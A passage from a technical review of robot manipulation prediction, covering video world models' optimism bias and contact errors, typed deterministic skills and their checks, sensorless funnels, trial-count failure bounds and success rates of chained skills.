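- Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model preserved the ranking of different policies. It reproduced arm movements accurately, but realistic object interaction remained difficult.
- *OSCAR* (2026) used recordings of seven policies from 65 real test sessions and reported a significant correlation between predicted and real success. It replayed the recorded actions, so the policies did not react to errors in the generated images.
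- *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks, with five real attempts for each pairing. Both of its world models made the tasks look easier than they were, the opposite of Veo's error.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Longer tasks are also harder to predict. When Ma and colleagues ran several video models for 40 seconds, many began well before the camera view drifted and objects lost their identity.

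### Typical contact errors

A generated video can show the arm moving correctly while the object does something impossible. *Point Dynamics as Proxy for Robotic World Models* (2026) shows a cup that rises with the gripper after the fingers open, and a slice of bread that separates from the spatula dragging it. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (2026), a box fails to turn when pushed, a can stays in the air when the fingers let go, and a rigid board stretches. Veo sometimes makes a new object appear while the gripper is handling another one.

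Some of these errors are easy to spot, but the box that fails to turn looks normal unless someone knows how it should have moved. A safety check on the crowded table could easily miss this error, because the predicted box slides straight past the jar, while the real one turns and may hit it. These errors arise because images do not directly show many of the quantities that determine the result. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a predicted hand that reaches the right object with the wrong grip, friction or force.

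### Predicting success for actions that fail

Video models also tend to show a task succeeding when the robot's actions would make it fail. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this *optimism bias* and found it throughout the 12 model configurations they tested. They attribute it to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and describe the prediction roughly as

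probability of a future ∝ (how likely it looks from the scene) × (how well it fits the action)

Suppose a model predicts a successful grasp with odds of 50 to 1 based on the scene alone. If accounting for the action cuts those odds by a factor of ten, the model still predicts success at 5 to 1. A model can therefore respond to the action and still predict the wrong outcome.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested this bias with actions that they knew would fail. They changed the commands in successful recordings, for example by loosening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist, and ran the altered commands in a simulator to see which ones failed. The world model gave each action a score for expected success, and they counted a score above 0.5 as a prediction of success.

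On one set of tasks, the model predicted success for about 80% of 484 failures. Xu and colleagues then trained it further on altered commands from that set, some successful and some not. The table compares this model with one given the same amount of further training on the original data. The ranking score is the chance that a successful action scores higher than a failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

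| Task set | Failures predicted to succeed | Successes predicted to fail | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (source of the new training data) | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 99% → 99% | 0.48 → 0.49 |

A low rate of missed failures can be misleading. In the last row, the model caught nearly every failure on LIBERO-10 because it predicted failure almost every time.

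Even the rates in the best row would make a weak filter. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 plans, of which 20 would fail. With the improved rates for the Goal tasks, a check would approve six of the failures and reject about 370 of the 980 good plans. The failure rate among the approved plans would fall from 2% to about 1%. These tests also count any unfinished task as a failure, while a safety check has to identify the failures that would hurt someone.

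Results on a real arm were similar. Xu and colleagues had models predict images of the arm picking up and placing a cup, then judged whether the images looked more like a recorded success or a recorded failure. A model given further training on successes alone predicted images that looked more like success for 27 of 30 failures. Two models trained on altered actions made this mistake for 10 and 12 of the 30.

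Other work supports adding failures to the training data. *VLAW* (2026) found that the original version of a video model called *Ctrl-World* was not accurate enough for tasks with much contact, and that training on real successes and failures improved it. In *DreamTrue* (2026), training on alternative actions cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, mainly because the model predicted fewer false successes after failed grasps. *DreamTrue* measured this error against a physics simulator, so the real-world error could be larger.

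### Physical correctness and visual quality

Several benchmarks now score physics separately from appearance, and they show frequent errors. In *Physion-Eval*, Du, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to examine videos of physical events from five leading generators. The experts found at least one physical error in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person ones. The videos cover physical events in general, not only robot contact, and a video with one small error counts the same as a video with many.

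Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-penetrating World Models*, tested whether movement in interactive video worlds passed through solid obstacles. The average violation rate across six models was 74%. It fell to 16% when a small added network used the model's internal codes to block moves that would pass through an obstacle. The codes therefore contained information about collisions that the generated video did not reflect. These worlds involve moving around a scene, not handling objects with a robot arm.

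In *CRONOS* (2026), people rated how well generated videos showed a physical event. Wan2.2 averaged 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, and every other rated model averaged below 2. Models that kept the background and objects stable could still get the event wrong, most clearly when something was supposed to fall.

Yang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in a pilot study of four models. DreamDojo-14B received the highest rating for visual quality, but in a related test the handled object kept its shape in only 37% of the model's videos. Happy Horse received a lower visual rating, but the object kept its shape in 90% of its videos.

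Ma and colleagues seem to contradict this, because visual fidelity was the best predictor of their human scores, with a correlation of 0.78. But their four-point scale gives extra credit for good-looking video as well as for the right outcome, so the scale itself produces some of that correlation. Their results also show that automatic scoring can be unreliable. When a general AI model rated contact, force and friction, its ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with the human scores.

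### Where learned models help, and where they are hard to trust

The best argument for learned models is the range of scenes they can cover. A physics simulator needs a shape and material properties for every object, and soft objects and people are especially hard to simulate, according to the Veo study. A video model can instead start from a photograph of a cluttered table. Some learned models also predict contact more directly. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes ParticleFormer, which predicts how points on objects of several materials will move, and OmniVTA, which uses touch readings to predict how contact develops.

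Wider coverage does not guarantee better predictions. Physics simulators made some of their largest errors on fast-moving cloth and solid foam, but *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* also reports errors with soft objects, including incorrect paper folding. Determining which approach predicts better would require testing both on the same recorded motions.

Errors in a learned model are also harder to trace than errors in a simulator. If a simulator wrongly predicts that a pushed box will topple, a developer can check the friction coefficient, the mass and the contact points. A video model has no separate friction value to inspect, and more training may correct the prediction for one push while changing the predictions for others.

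A learned world model's confidence is also hard to use. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a second network to score how reliable each short piece of generated video is. The score combines image quality with how well the appearance, depth and movement match a real recording. It is not the probability that a box will fall, and the second network also has to learn from examples. Unfamiliar failures are a particular problem. *DexTacWAM* (2026), which predicts both images and touch, generally gave plausible predictions until the first slip or missed grasp. Its predictions then got worse because its training data contained only successes.

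Errors can be easier to trace when one component predicts motion and another renders it. In *Point Dynamics as Proxy for Robotic World Models*, a physics simulator predicts how points in the scene will move, and the video model mainly turns that motion into images. In the paper's examples, this corrects the error in which the cup rose with the open gripper. The prediction then depends on the simulator's contact model, including its friction values and the single outcome it produces.

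## What typed and deterministic skills make predictable

A simulator or world model has to predict the outcome of any motion the robot's planner proposes. Developers can narrow this task by limiting the robot to a short list of typed skills. The robot then makes far fewer kinds of contact, though the physics of contact stays the same. Developers can test these kinds of contact in advance and leave out the ones that fail most often.

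### A placing skill written out

The last step in moving the wooden box is to set it on the shelf. A typed skill for this step could have the form *place(object, surface, x, y)*. For a shelf 80 cm wide and 30 cm deep, a developer might define it like this:

| Part of the skill | Definition |
|---|---|
| *object* | The name of one rigid object in the robot's map of the scene, weighing up to 2 kg |
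| *surface* | The name of one level surface in the map |
| *x*, *y* | Where the centre of the object's base should go, in metres from the shelf's front left corner: *x* from 0.10 to 0.70, *y* from 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Preconditions | The gripper holds the object, the target area is empty, the arm can reach it, and nobody is within 50 cm of the path |
| Effects | The object stands upright within 1 cm of (*x*, *y*), and the gripper is empty |
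| Stop, success | The wrist sensor shows that the shelf is carrying the object's weight |
| Stop, failure | The sideways force passes 10 newtons, the object is 1 cm below the expected height without touching anything, or 15 seconds have gone by |

The planner supplies four values, and the skill's own code works out the path, speed and grip. *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this division of work on a real robot arm. A language model turns an instruction into a short task description, and its prompt forbids it to give joint angles, paths, speeds or gripper openings. The plug-insertion skill has limits like those in the table. It advances at 3 mm/s, capped at 8 mm/s, to a target depth of 16 mm, and times out after 120 seconds.

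### Errors that a type check catches and misses

A type check compares the arguments in a call with their declared number, types and ranges. Software can then check the named objects, the preconditions and the map. The table shows what each check can establish for the placing skill.

| Call or situation | What catches the error |
|---|---|
| *place(box, shelf, 0.40)* | Type check: one argument is missing |
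| *place(box, shelf, "left", 0.15)* | Type check: *x* has to be a number |
| *place(box, shelf, 40, 15)*, in centimetres | Type check: both numbers are out of range |
| *place(teapot, shelf, 0.40, 0.15)*, with no teapot in the scene | Check of object names |
| *place(box, shelf, 0.40, 0.15)*, before the robot has picked up the box | Precondition check |
| The same call after the pick, with a vase on that spot | Map check, if the camera has seen the vase |
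| The same call, with the shelf 2 cm lower than the map shows | Stop condition, once the arm is moving |
| The same call, with the box tilted 20 degrees in the gripper | Nothing in the definition |

The last error matters most for the person next to the shelf. If the box's weight is in the middle, its centre of mass is 15 cm above the base and 5 cm from the edge, so it will fall over if the gripper releases it tilted more than about 18 degrees. The developer could add a precondition on tilt, but the robot would need a way to measure the tilt.

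*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds such checks into a small command language for a household robot. The compiler rejects a negative distance, a navigation command with two numbers instead of three, or a trip that begins before the robot has started its mapping program. A second set of checks runs while the robot works. For example, "forward 3" is a valid command, but the robot will not carry it out if there is less free space than that ahead.

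The robot completed 12 to 14 of 15 real household tasks with this system, depending on the language model, and 3 to 6 when the same models wrote ordinary Python code without checks. The checked system could also revise a program up to five times and had a simpler language and clearer error messages, so the type check accounts for only part of the gain. A task counted as a success if the program ran without errors or failures, which is a weaker standard than the placing skill's effects require.

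Better models make fewer of the mistakes that a type check catches. In *Robot Planning via LLM Proposals and Symbolic Verification* (2026), a language model wrote new skills for an agent in a simulated grid world. None of its code had syntax errors, but only half of the new skills worked the first time, and the rest ran but did the wrong thing.

Precondition checks also depend on the robot's information about the scene. Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *CAPE*, gave a four-legged robot with one arm 14 skills, such as *pick up* and *open*, and checked their preconditions outside the language model. If the model proposed putting away cereal that the robot was not holding, the software reported the error to the model and requested a correction. This works when the software has an accurate record of what is in the gripper. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that robot programs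 generally use the positions and outlines from their vision software without verifying them.

A range check can also miss part of what the robot is moving. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), the robot's built-in checks covered only one point on the tool, not whatever the gripper was holding. In several failed trials, the robot pressed an object into the table until an emergency stop halted the arm.

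### Identical commands and different results

A deterministic skill gives the same commands whenever it receives the same inputs. The inputs usually include sensor readings, which vary slightly even when nothing in the scene has moved. If the shelf height estimated from the camera image is 2 mm higher on the second attempt, the arm will follow a slightly different path.

Friction, the position of the box in the gripper and the unevenness of the shelf can vary even when the commands are identical. The MIT robot's identical pushes left the block at different angles, largely because of friction.

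The results of fast motions are even harder to predict. In Ren and colleagues' package-flipping skill, the robot grips a corner of the package, lifts it 45 cm and waits three seconds. It then moves quickly through 20 cm, opening the gripper halfway so that the package turns over in the air. The distances and timing were the same in all 30 trials, but the package landed with its label up in only 23. The trials were not exact repeats, because the package started in a different place each time. Ren and colleagues say the result depended on how stable the grip was and when the package left the gripper.

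A typed skill does not have to be deterministic. Ren and colleagues plan the arm's path through free space with RRTConnect, a program that tries random arm positions, so the same call can produce different paths. A neural network that turns images into motor commands is deterministic if it uses no random numbers, but the robot's motion may still be hard to predict because a shadow on the table changes the input. Determinism is most useful for a skill with few inputs, since a developer can then reproduce a failure by entering the same values.

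### What becomes easier to model and test

Ren and colleagues' arm has six joints and receives commands 250 times a second, so a five-second placement involves 7,500 numbers. An unrestricted controller could vary any of them. The placing skill takes only two names and two coordinates. The permitted range of *x* and *y* contains 39 positions on a 5 cm grid, and a team could try the box at all of them in an afternoon.

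A developer can also set the ranges so that the uncertain quantities matter less. For example, a push skill can have a maximum contact height. If μ is no more than 1.0 and the contents have shifted by no more than 1 cm, a smooth fingertip pushing below 4 cm will slide the wooden box without tipping it, and the robot does not need to know the exact friction or exactly where the weight sits.

This limit is right for a box 10 cm deep. A box half as deep, with the same shift in its contents, could tip at 1.5 cm, so the developer has to either vary the permitted height with the object's depth or restrict the skill to objects of known size. The skill could also exclude the contact points and directions where Bauza and Rodriguez found the widest spread, but only for objects and surfaces that someone has measured.

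Separate skills also make faults easier to trace. When one of Ren and colleagues' skills fails, the task stops and the software reports the cause. Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, log every call with its arguments and return errors under fixed names, such as "TargetUnreachable". When their robot hit something while reaching for a piece of fruit, they traced the collision to a wrong position estimate near the edge of the camera's view and didn't need to change the skill.

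### Actions that reduce uncertainty

Roboticists call an action a *funnel* if it brings a wide range of starting states into a narrow range of end states. Setting down the box is a simple example. If the gripper releases the box at rest on a level shelf, the box rocks back onto its base from any tilt up to about 18 degrees, so the robot does not have to know the tilt.

LaValle (2020) explains in *Nonprehensile Manipulation* that even without sensors, uncertainty about an object can shrink as the object moves along the surfaces it touches. Erdmann and Mason (1988) demonstrated this in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation* with a tray attached to a robot arm. They dropped a flat object into the tray at an unknown angle and tilted the tray in a planned series of directions. The object slid into walls and corners, and for some objects a suitable series of tilts left only one possible orientation.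 Their planner found the tilts using a simple model of sliding, and they reported that the resulting programs worked "sometimes".

Goldberg (1993), in *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, used a gripper with two parallel jaws instead of a tray. One of his examples is a rectangle whose sides are in the ratio 3 to 2, such as a block measuring 6 cm by 4 cm. If its long side makes an angle φ with the jaws, between 0 and 90 degrees, the distance between the jaws when both touch the block is

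width = 6 sin φ + 4 cos φ

As frictionless jaws close, the block turns in whichever direction makes this width smaller. The width is greatest at 56.3 degrees, so the outcome depends on which side of that angle the block starts:

1. *First squeeze.* If φ starts below 56.3 degrees, the long side ends up flat against the jaws. If it starts above, the short side does. Every starting angle leads to one of these two results.
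2. *Turn.* The gripper opens and turns by 45 degrees. In both cases the long side is now 45 degrees from the jaws, on one side or the other.
3. *Second squeeze.* Since 45 is less than 56.3, the long side ends up flat against the jaws in both cases.

After two squeezes, the block is at a known angle, even though the robot hasn't measured it. The plan has a margin of 11.3 degrees (56.3 minus 45), so it still works if the gripper turns slightly too far or the block shifts between squeezes.

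Goldberg proved that a plan of this kind exists for every flat part with straight sides. The plan fixes the part's final orientation, except where the part's outline or the gripper's symmetry makes two orientations equivalent. The proof assumes a known shape, slow motion and no friction at the jaws. With friction, a part can wedge between the jaws at two opposite corners. In laboratory tests of a related method, where one jaw pushes the part before the other touches it, two parts behaved as predicted in "almost all trials", but occasionally a part did not finish turning during the push. Goldberg suggested that the push was too short or that his estimate of the centre of mass was wrong.

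Uneven friction limits how much a funnel can do. Mannam, Volkov and colleagues (2018), in *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences*, replaced the planned tilts with random ones and measured the remaining uncertainty with *entropy*:

H = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ

They divided the possible positions and angles of an L-shaped Allen key into cells, and fᵢ is the share of trials in which the key ended up in cell *i*. If the key always ends up in the same cell, H is zero. In simulation, 29 of 43 random series of 50 tilts brought H to zero. The fastest took eight tilts, compared with five for Erdmann and Mason's plan.

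Mannam and colleagues repeated the fastest series with friction that varied across the simulated tray. It still brought entropy to zero on 10 of 13 trays with slight variation, but on none of the seven with more. They also ran the series 500 times on a real aluminium tray, shaking the tray before each run. Entropy started at about 3.9 bits, equivalent to about 15 equally likely cells. It fell, but stayed higher than expected from the simulations.

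Mannam and colleagues explain the result by two opposing effects. Pressing the key against a wall removes uncertainty, while sliding it across an uneven floor adds some. Knocking it hard against a wall adds much more, because the key rebounds and small differences grow. A funnel therefore works best with slow movement and firm contact.

If the shelf has a back wall, the wall can also act as a funnel. The robot could set the box down about 2 cm in front of the wall and push it back, low down, until the force rises. This would remove a 1 cm error in the box's initial position. However, the robot could then place the box only against the wall, not at any *x* and *y*. Grasping involves a similar choice. *Interactive Perception* (2016), a survey, describes a planner that makes the robot push its open hand towards an object, without feedback, so that the object slides between the fingers and neighbouring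 objects move aside. If one of those neighbours is a glass jar, the robot may have to avoid moving it.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

A skill that stays the same can be tested many times, and the number of trials limits what the test can show. Suppose each placement fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05:

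p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The last column below uses the 33 seconds that Ren and colleagues' robot needed to pick up and sort one object.

| Trials with no failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5.5 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 17 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.8 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 28 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 11.5 days |

If one trial fails, the robot needs about 470 trials instead of 300 to support the 1% bound.

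Long tests also wear out the equipment. Mannam and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,460 runs for a good estimate of the entropy, but stopped at 500 because the metal key was wearing down the metal tray. A team that ran 30,000 placements would have to replace gripper pads and check that the new ones behave like the old.

The bound covers only the conditions that the trials sampled. If all 300 placements used the wooden box, they provide no bound for a bag of rice, which sags when the gripper lets go. If a fifth of later placements involve such bags and one bag in ten falls, the overall failure rate is at least 2%, twice the bound. The bound also doesn't cover a new shelf surface, a different camera position or a change to the controller, because each can change *p*. Engineers may have good physical reasons to expect the old result to carry over, but they are then relying on those reasons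 rather than on the 300 trials.

Even with the same objects, a planner can make the bound invalid. Suppose the placing skill always fails in one small area covering 0.5% of the permitted positions, perhaps where the shelf has a raised screw. A test of 300 random positions has a 22% chance of missing this area. If the planner usually chooses that area because it is close to the arm, most placements may fail. Testers can reduce this risk by choosing positions the way the planner does, or by deliberately testing the edges of each range.

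### Language models limited to typed skills

In several systems from 2025 and 2026, a language model chooses what to do but can only act by calling typed skills. Hong and colleagues built one that pours in a kitchen. The model calls skills through the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for connecting language models to outside tools. A pouring call specifies a target container, a tilt angle up to a fixed maximum and a duration. The software checks that every field is present and has the right type, that the numbers are in range, and that the container is in the scene. It then expands the call into a fixed series of motions and tests them for reach and collisions before the arm moves.

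The group compared three versions on the same robot, with the same vision and motion-planning software and ten physical trials per task. The first combined typed calls with a fixed order of steps (pick, move, pour, place). The second was a hand-written script without a language model. The third kept the typed calls and all the checks but not the fixed order.

| Task | Typed calls, fixed order | Script | Typed calls, no fixed order |
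|---|---|---|---|
| One source container | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Several sources | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Water, coffee beans and solids such as eggs | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cluttered scene | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | 29 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The script is the most predictable of the three, and in the simplest scene it did as well as any. In the cluttered scene, it failed nine times out of ten because it could not adapt to distracting objects and tight spaces. The type check achieves little by itself. Every call in the last column's trials had to pass the same checks, and 21 of the 40 trials still failed.

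In some of those failures, the checks rejected every motion the planner found, and the trial ended with nothing spilled or broken. When Hong and colleagues stopped the system from trying again after such a failure, successes fell from 29 to 10 out of 40. A success rate therefore counts refusals, which are safe, the same as spills and collisions, which may not be. Hong and colleagues also don't predict how the water or beans will flow. They only keep the tilt small and slow.

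Ren and colleagues ran 30 real trials of each of four tasks:

| Task | Successes | Difficulties they report |
|---|---|---|
| Sort ten objects into two boxes | 279 of 300 objects; all ten in 16 of 30 trials | – |
| Pour from a bottle or can | 24 of 30 | How the liquid flowed |
| Insert a plug | 25 of 30 | The socket left the camera's view |
| Flip a package | 23 of 30 | Grip stability and release timing |

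The counts include failures from dropped camera images and from a robot that overheated and disconnected. The sorting result shows that a robot can have a good success rate on each object but a poor one on the whole task. Sorting also benefited from a funnel, because the robot dropped each object over the middle of an open box, and the walls kept the object from going far.

Each new task after sorting needed only one new skill, and the existing skills did not change. Earlier tests of those skills therefore remain useful, provided the new task uses them in similar conditions. Ren and colleagues also say that reuse cuts setup time for a new task by 40% to 80%, but they describe the underlying figures as illustrative.

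In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), the planner also calls typed skills, but a trained network carries out each one. The robot completed 85.3% of 600 skill executions and 47 of 60 full tasks. Only two of the 13 failed tasks were due to the planner misreading an image. The other 11 were due to execution errors, timeouts, or not asking the user about an ambiguous instruction. Limiting the planner to typed calls does little to prevent execution errors and timeouts, which arise after the call.

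### What a fixed library leaves out

The alternative is an *end-to-end policy*, a network trained to turn images and instructions directly into motion. Its developers do not have to foresee each kind of movement. With a skill library, developers must design and test every skill by hand, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. They add that tasks with complicated contact or soft objects may not divide into steps with clear goals.

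The other advantage of an end-to-end policy is that it can correct its motion along the way. *TiPToP* (2026) is a modular system that builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from the first camera image, plans a motion and then follows it without taking another image. An end-to-end policy takes in new images many times a second. If the box catches on the lip of the shelf, the policy may lift the box slightly and carry on, even though nobody wrote a skill for this. The placing skill would stop at 10 newtons and report a failure.

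Some systems try to get both by having a language model write new programs from basic commands. In *CaP-X* (2026), when such a program could not find a good grasp, it moved the robot to get a better view, which a human-written program did not do. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, the robot recovered from a mistaken assumption in 10 of its 30 successful trials.

The same freedom caused one of that study's failures. The model mistook a rectangular hole in a toy shape sorter for the square one. It kept trying to push the block in, with more force each time, until the arm's emergency stop triggered. A typed insertion skill with a force limit would have stopped earlier. A safety check also does not have to predict corrections that the library leaves out.

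Writing programs also creates new ways to fail. *OpenRUA* (2026) classified 413 failed benchmark attempts by robots running programs written by a language model. About a quarter failed because of errors in how the programs handled control, perception or waiting. Other attempts ran out of time because of events the programs weren't written to handle, such as a freezer door swinging shut while the robot was fetching a tray.

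### Results on similar tasks

Few studies compare typed skills and end-to-end policies on the same task and robot. The closest comparison across separate studies is for placing and insertion. The end-to-end figures come from *ImaginationPolicy* (2025), which ran 100 real trials per task. Brackets show 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

| Task | Typed skills | End-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|
| Placing | Fruit into a bowl, Hong and colleagues: 9 of 10 (60–98%) | Object on a table, *ImaginationPolicy*: 95 of 100 (89–98%) |
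| Insertion | Plug into a socket, Ren and colleagues: 25 of 30 (66–93%) | Wire into a clamp, *ImaginationPolicy*: 87 of 100 (79–92%) |

The intervals overlap, and the robots, objects and rules for success all differ, so the table doesn't show that either approach is better. A bowl catches fruit that lands off-centre, while *ImaginationPolicy* counted a placement as a failure if the object later fell over or the arm hit anything on the way.

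End-to-end policies also vary greatly in how often they succeed. *X-World* (2026) tested four of them on six tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a bowl in a drawer, with 120 real trials per policy. The best policy succeeded 98 times and the worst 54 times. A comparison between one policy and one skill library is therefore weak evidence about the two approaches in general.

Two benchmarks tested both approaches on the same tasks. In *CaP-X*, programs built from basic commands matched or outperformed trained policies, even when the testers moved the objects or reworded the instructions. But the strongest version compared images before and after each step and added skills it had written itself, so its library was not fixed. In *GeoMind* (2026), systems that first identify a target and then run a scripted motion had low success rates on tests of spatial understanding. According to the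 paper, the two kinds of system work too differently for a fully controlled comparison.

None of these comparisons measures how well anyone could have predicted the individual failures. The trial-count calculation applies equally to typed skills and end-to-end policies, so 300 clean trials would support the same 1% bound for either. But it is harder to say which conditions the bound covers for an end-to-end policy. A tester can list the objects, surfaces and coordinates that the placing skill accepts, although friction and grip will still vary. An end-to-end policy responds to the whole image, so a different lamp or a patterned tablecloth may count as a new condition. Retraining the network to improve one task can also change how it performs all the others.

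## Predicting what a skill will do, alone and in a chain

Moving the wooden box takes four skills in a row: push, pick, carry and place. A team can test each one separately, but on the robot each skill starts from the state the last one left. Suppose *holding(box)* is the effect of the pick skill and a precondition of the place skill. *holding(box)* is true whatever angle the box hangs at in the gripper. A planner that compares only these symbols will therefore allow placing to follow picking even when the box is tilted by more than about 18 degrees and will fall over when the gripper releases it.

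### When symbols are enough for planning

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, worked out what symbols have to express before a planner can rely on them. They treat a symbol as the name of a set of states, together with a test for whether the current state belongs to the set. For each skill *o*, the *initiation set* I contains the states from which the skill can run. The *image* Im(Z, *o*) contains every state that the skill might leave behind if it starts somewhere in the set Z. A plan of two skills that starts somewhere in Z is certain to run to the end if, and only if,

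Z ⊆ I₁ and Im(Z, *o*₁) ⊆ I₂

where ⊆ means "lies entirely inside". For a longer plan, the software works out the image of each skill in turn and repeats the comparison. The goal counts as a final skill that can start only once the robot has reached it. Symbols that express the initiation sets and images are therefore both necessary and sufficient for judging whether a plan will work.

Suppose the pick skill can leave the box at any tilt up to 25 degrees, but placing works only up to 18 degrees. The two sets overlap, but the first does not lie inside the second, so the plan fails the test. If a developer has written *holding(box)* as the only precondition for placing, the initiation set wrongly includes every tilt, and the plan passes because the proof assumes that the sets are correct.

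Working out an image can be arbitrarily hard. It is much easier for a skill that ends in the same small set of states wherever it starts, because one effect symbol can then replace the image. Software can compare the end states of every skill with the initiation set of every other, and any path through the matching pairs is a workable plan. Konidaris and colleagues extended this to skills that change only part of the state. Using such symbols, a standard planner solved a simulated playroom task with 33 state variables in a few milliseconds.

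Picking up the box does not meet this condition, because the tilt depends on where the fingers close. Konidaris and colleagues suggest splitting such a skill by its starting states. For example, they split a skill for walking through whichever door the robot is facing into a separate skill for each door. A developer could likewise split the pick into a centred grasp, which leads to *holding_upright(box)*, and an off-centre grasp, which leads to *holding_tilted(box)*. The robot then has to determine which grasp it is making, but a camera cannot show where the weight sits inside a closed box.

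In the extended method, each skill has a list of the variables it changes, and the planner assumes that everything else stays the same. Carrying changes the position of the box but not its angle in the gripper, so the hidden tilt from the pick remains when the box reaches the shelf. Contact makes these lists easy to get wrong. If the gripper brushes the jar during the pick, the jar moves, even though the list for the pick includes only the gripper and the box.

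Another approach keeps the symbols simple and adds a second search for the details they leave out. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022), an outer loop uses symbols such as *Grasped(robot, stick)* to find a sequence of skills, and an inner loop samples the details of each skill. For the box, the inner loop could try several grasps and keep one that leaves the box upright enough to place. To do this, it would need a model that predicts the box's tilt from the grasp.

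### Ten skills at 98%

Suppose a task needs ten skills, and each of them fails in 2 runs out of 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Without independence, the answer depends on how the failures overlap:

| How the failures fall | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 80 |
| Independently | about 82 |
| All in the same two runs | 98 |

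A shared cause, such as a badly aligned camera, moves the result towards 98, because it spoils several skills in the same runs.

These limits hold only if each skill succeeds 98% of the time from the states that the chain actually produces. Separate tests may not measure that. Suppose testers put the box upright in the gripper before each placement, and 98% of placements succeed. In the chain, one successful pick in ten leaves the box tilted too far, and all of those placements fail. The success rate of placing after a successful pick is then

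0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0 = 88%

If the pick itself succeeds 98% of the time, the two skills together succeed in 86% of runs. Multiplying the separate test results would have given 96%. The correct calculation conditions each rate on what came before:

P(all succeed) = P(1st) × P(2nd | 1st) × P(3rd | 1st and 2nd) × …

A record that each earlier skill "succeeded" is still too coarse if it omits the tilt. A better method passes a probability distribution over states from each skill to the next. According to *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017), the probability that each skill can run from a given state and the distribution of states it leaves behind are enough to calculate any plan's probability of success.

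Chained skills also need more testing. Completing 300 trials without a failure is evidence that a skill's failure rate is below 1%, but a chain of ten such skills could still fail in up to 10% of runs. To keep the whole chain below 1% without assuming that failures are independent, each skill must stay below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 failure-free trials per skill to support. The team could instead run the complete chain 300 times. This takes far less testing and starts each skill from the right states, but the result applies only to that chain.

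### Five kinds of skill-effect model

A *skill-effect model* predicts the result of a whole skill without simulating each instant. Kim, Shanthi and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds in *Grounded in Contact*. Each model receives a depth camera's partial view of an object and the table, plus the gripper's position and orientation at the start and end of the skill, and predicts how the object will move and turn. The group trained a separate model for each of four skills: horizontal push, vertical push, pick and place.

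| Model | Prediction | Time to plan one push |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One movement | 0.4 s |
| Gaussian | One bell curve around an average movement | 1.5 s |
| Mixture density network | A weighted sum of five bell curves | 2.2 s |
| State tokenisation | Probabilities for 512 standard shifts and 512 standard rotations | 24 s |
| Flow matching | Samples, each made by turning a random movement into a plausible one in five steps | 49 s |

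The times are for a planner that compares 1,000 candidate pushes in each of ten rounds. The last three models can represent separate outcomes, such as sliding and toppling, which the first two tend to average or blur together. But state tokenisation predicts the shift and the rotation independently, so it can mistakenly combine the shift from a slide with the rotation from a topple.

All the training data came from the simulator Isaac Sim, where two robot arms handled 44 models of household items and 50 simple shapes such as cylinders and L-blocks. Kim and colleagues first ran each skill normally, then repeated it with random changes to the object's position or the gripper's motion to produce failures. Each skill had between 48,899 and 103,804 training examples. About 17% of the push examples barely moved the object, and about 40% of the pick examples failed to lift it. About four-fifths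 of the placing examples released the object from a height of 10 to 50 cm, so they were more like drops than careful placements.

### Predicting which outcome will occur

To test whether a model predicts the right kind of outcome, Kim and colleagues used the *Brier score*:

score = Σ (predicted probability of a class − actual result)²

The actual result is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. For pushing and placing, the classes are that the object stays on the same side, that it topples onto another side, and that the result is physically invalid. For picking, the classes are held, not held and invalid. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a fully confident wrong one scores 2. The table gives averages over three training runs.

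| Skill | Deterministic | Gaussian | Mixture | Tokenisation | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal push | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Vertical push | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pick | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Place | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

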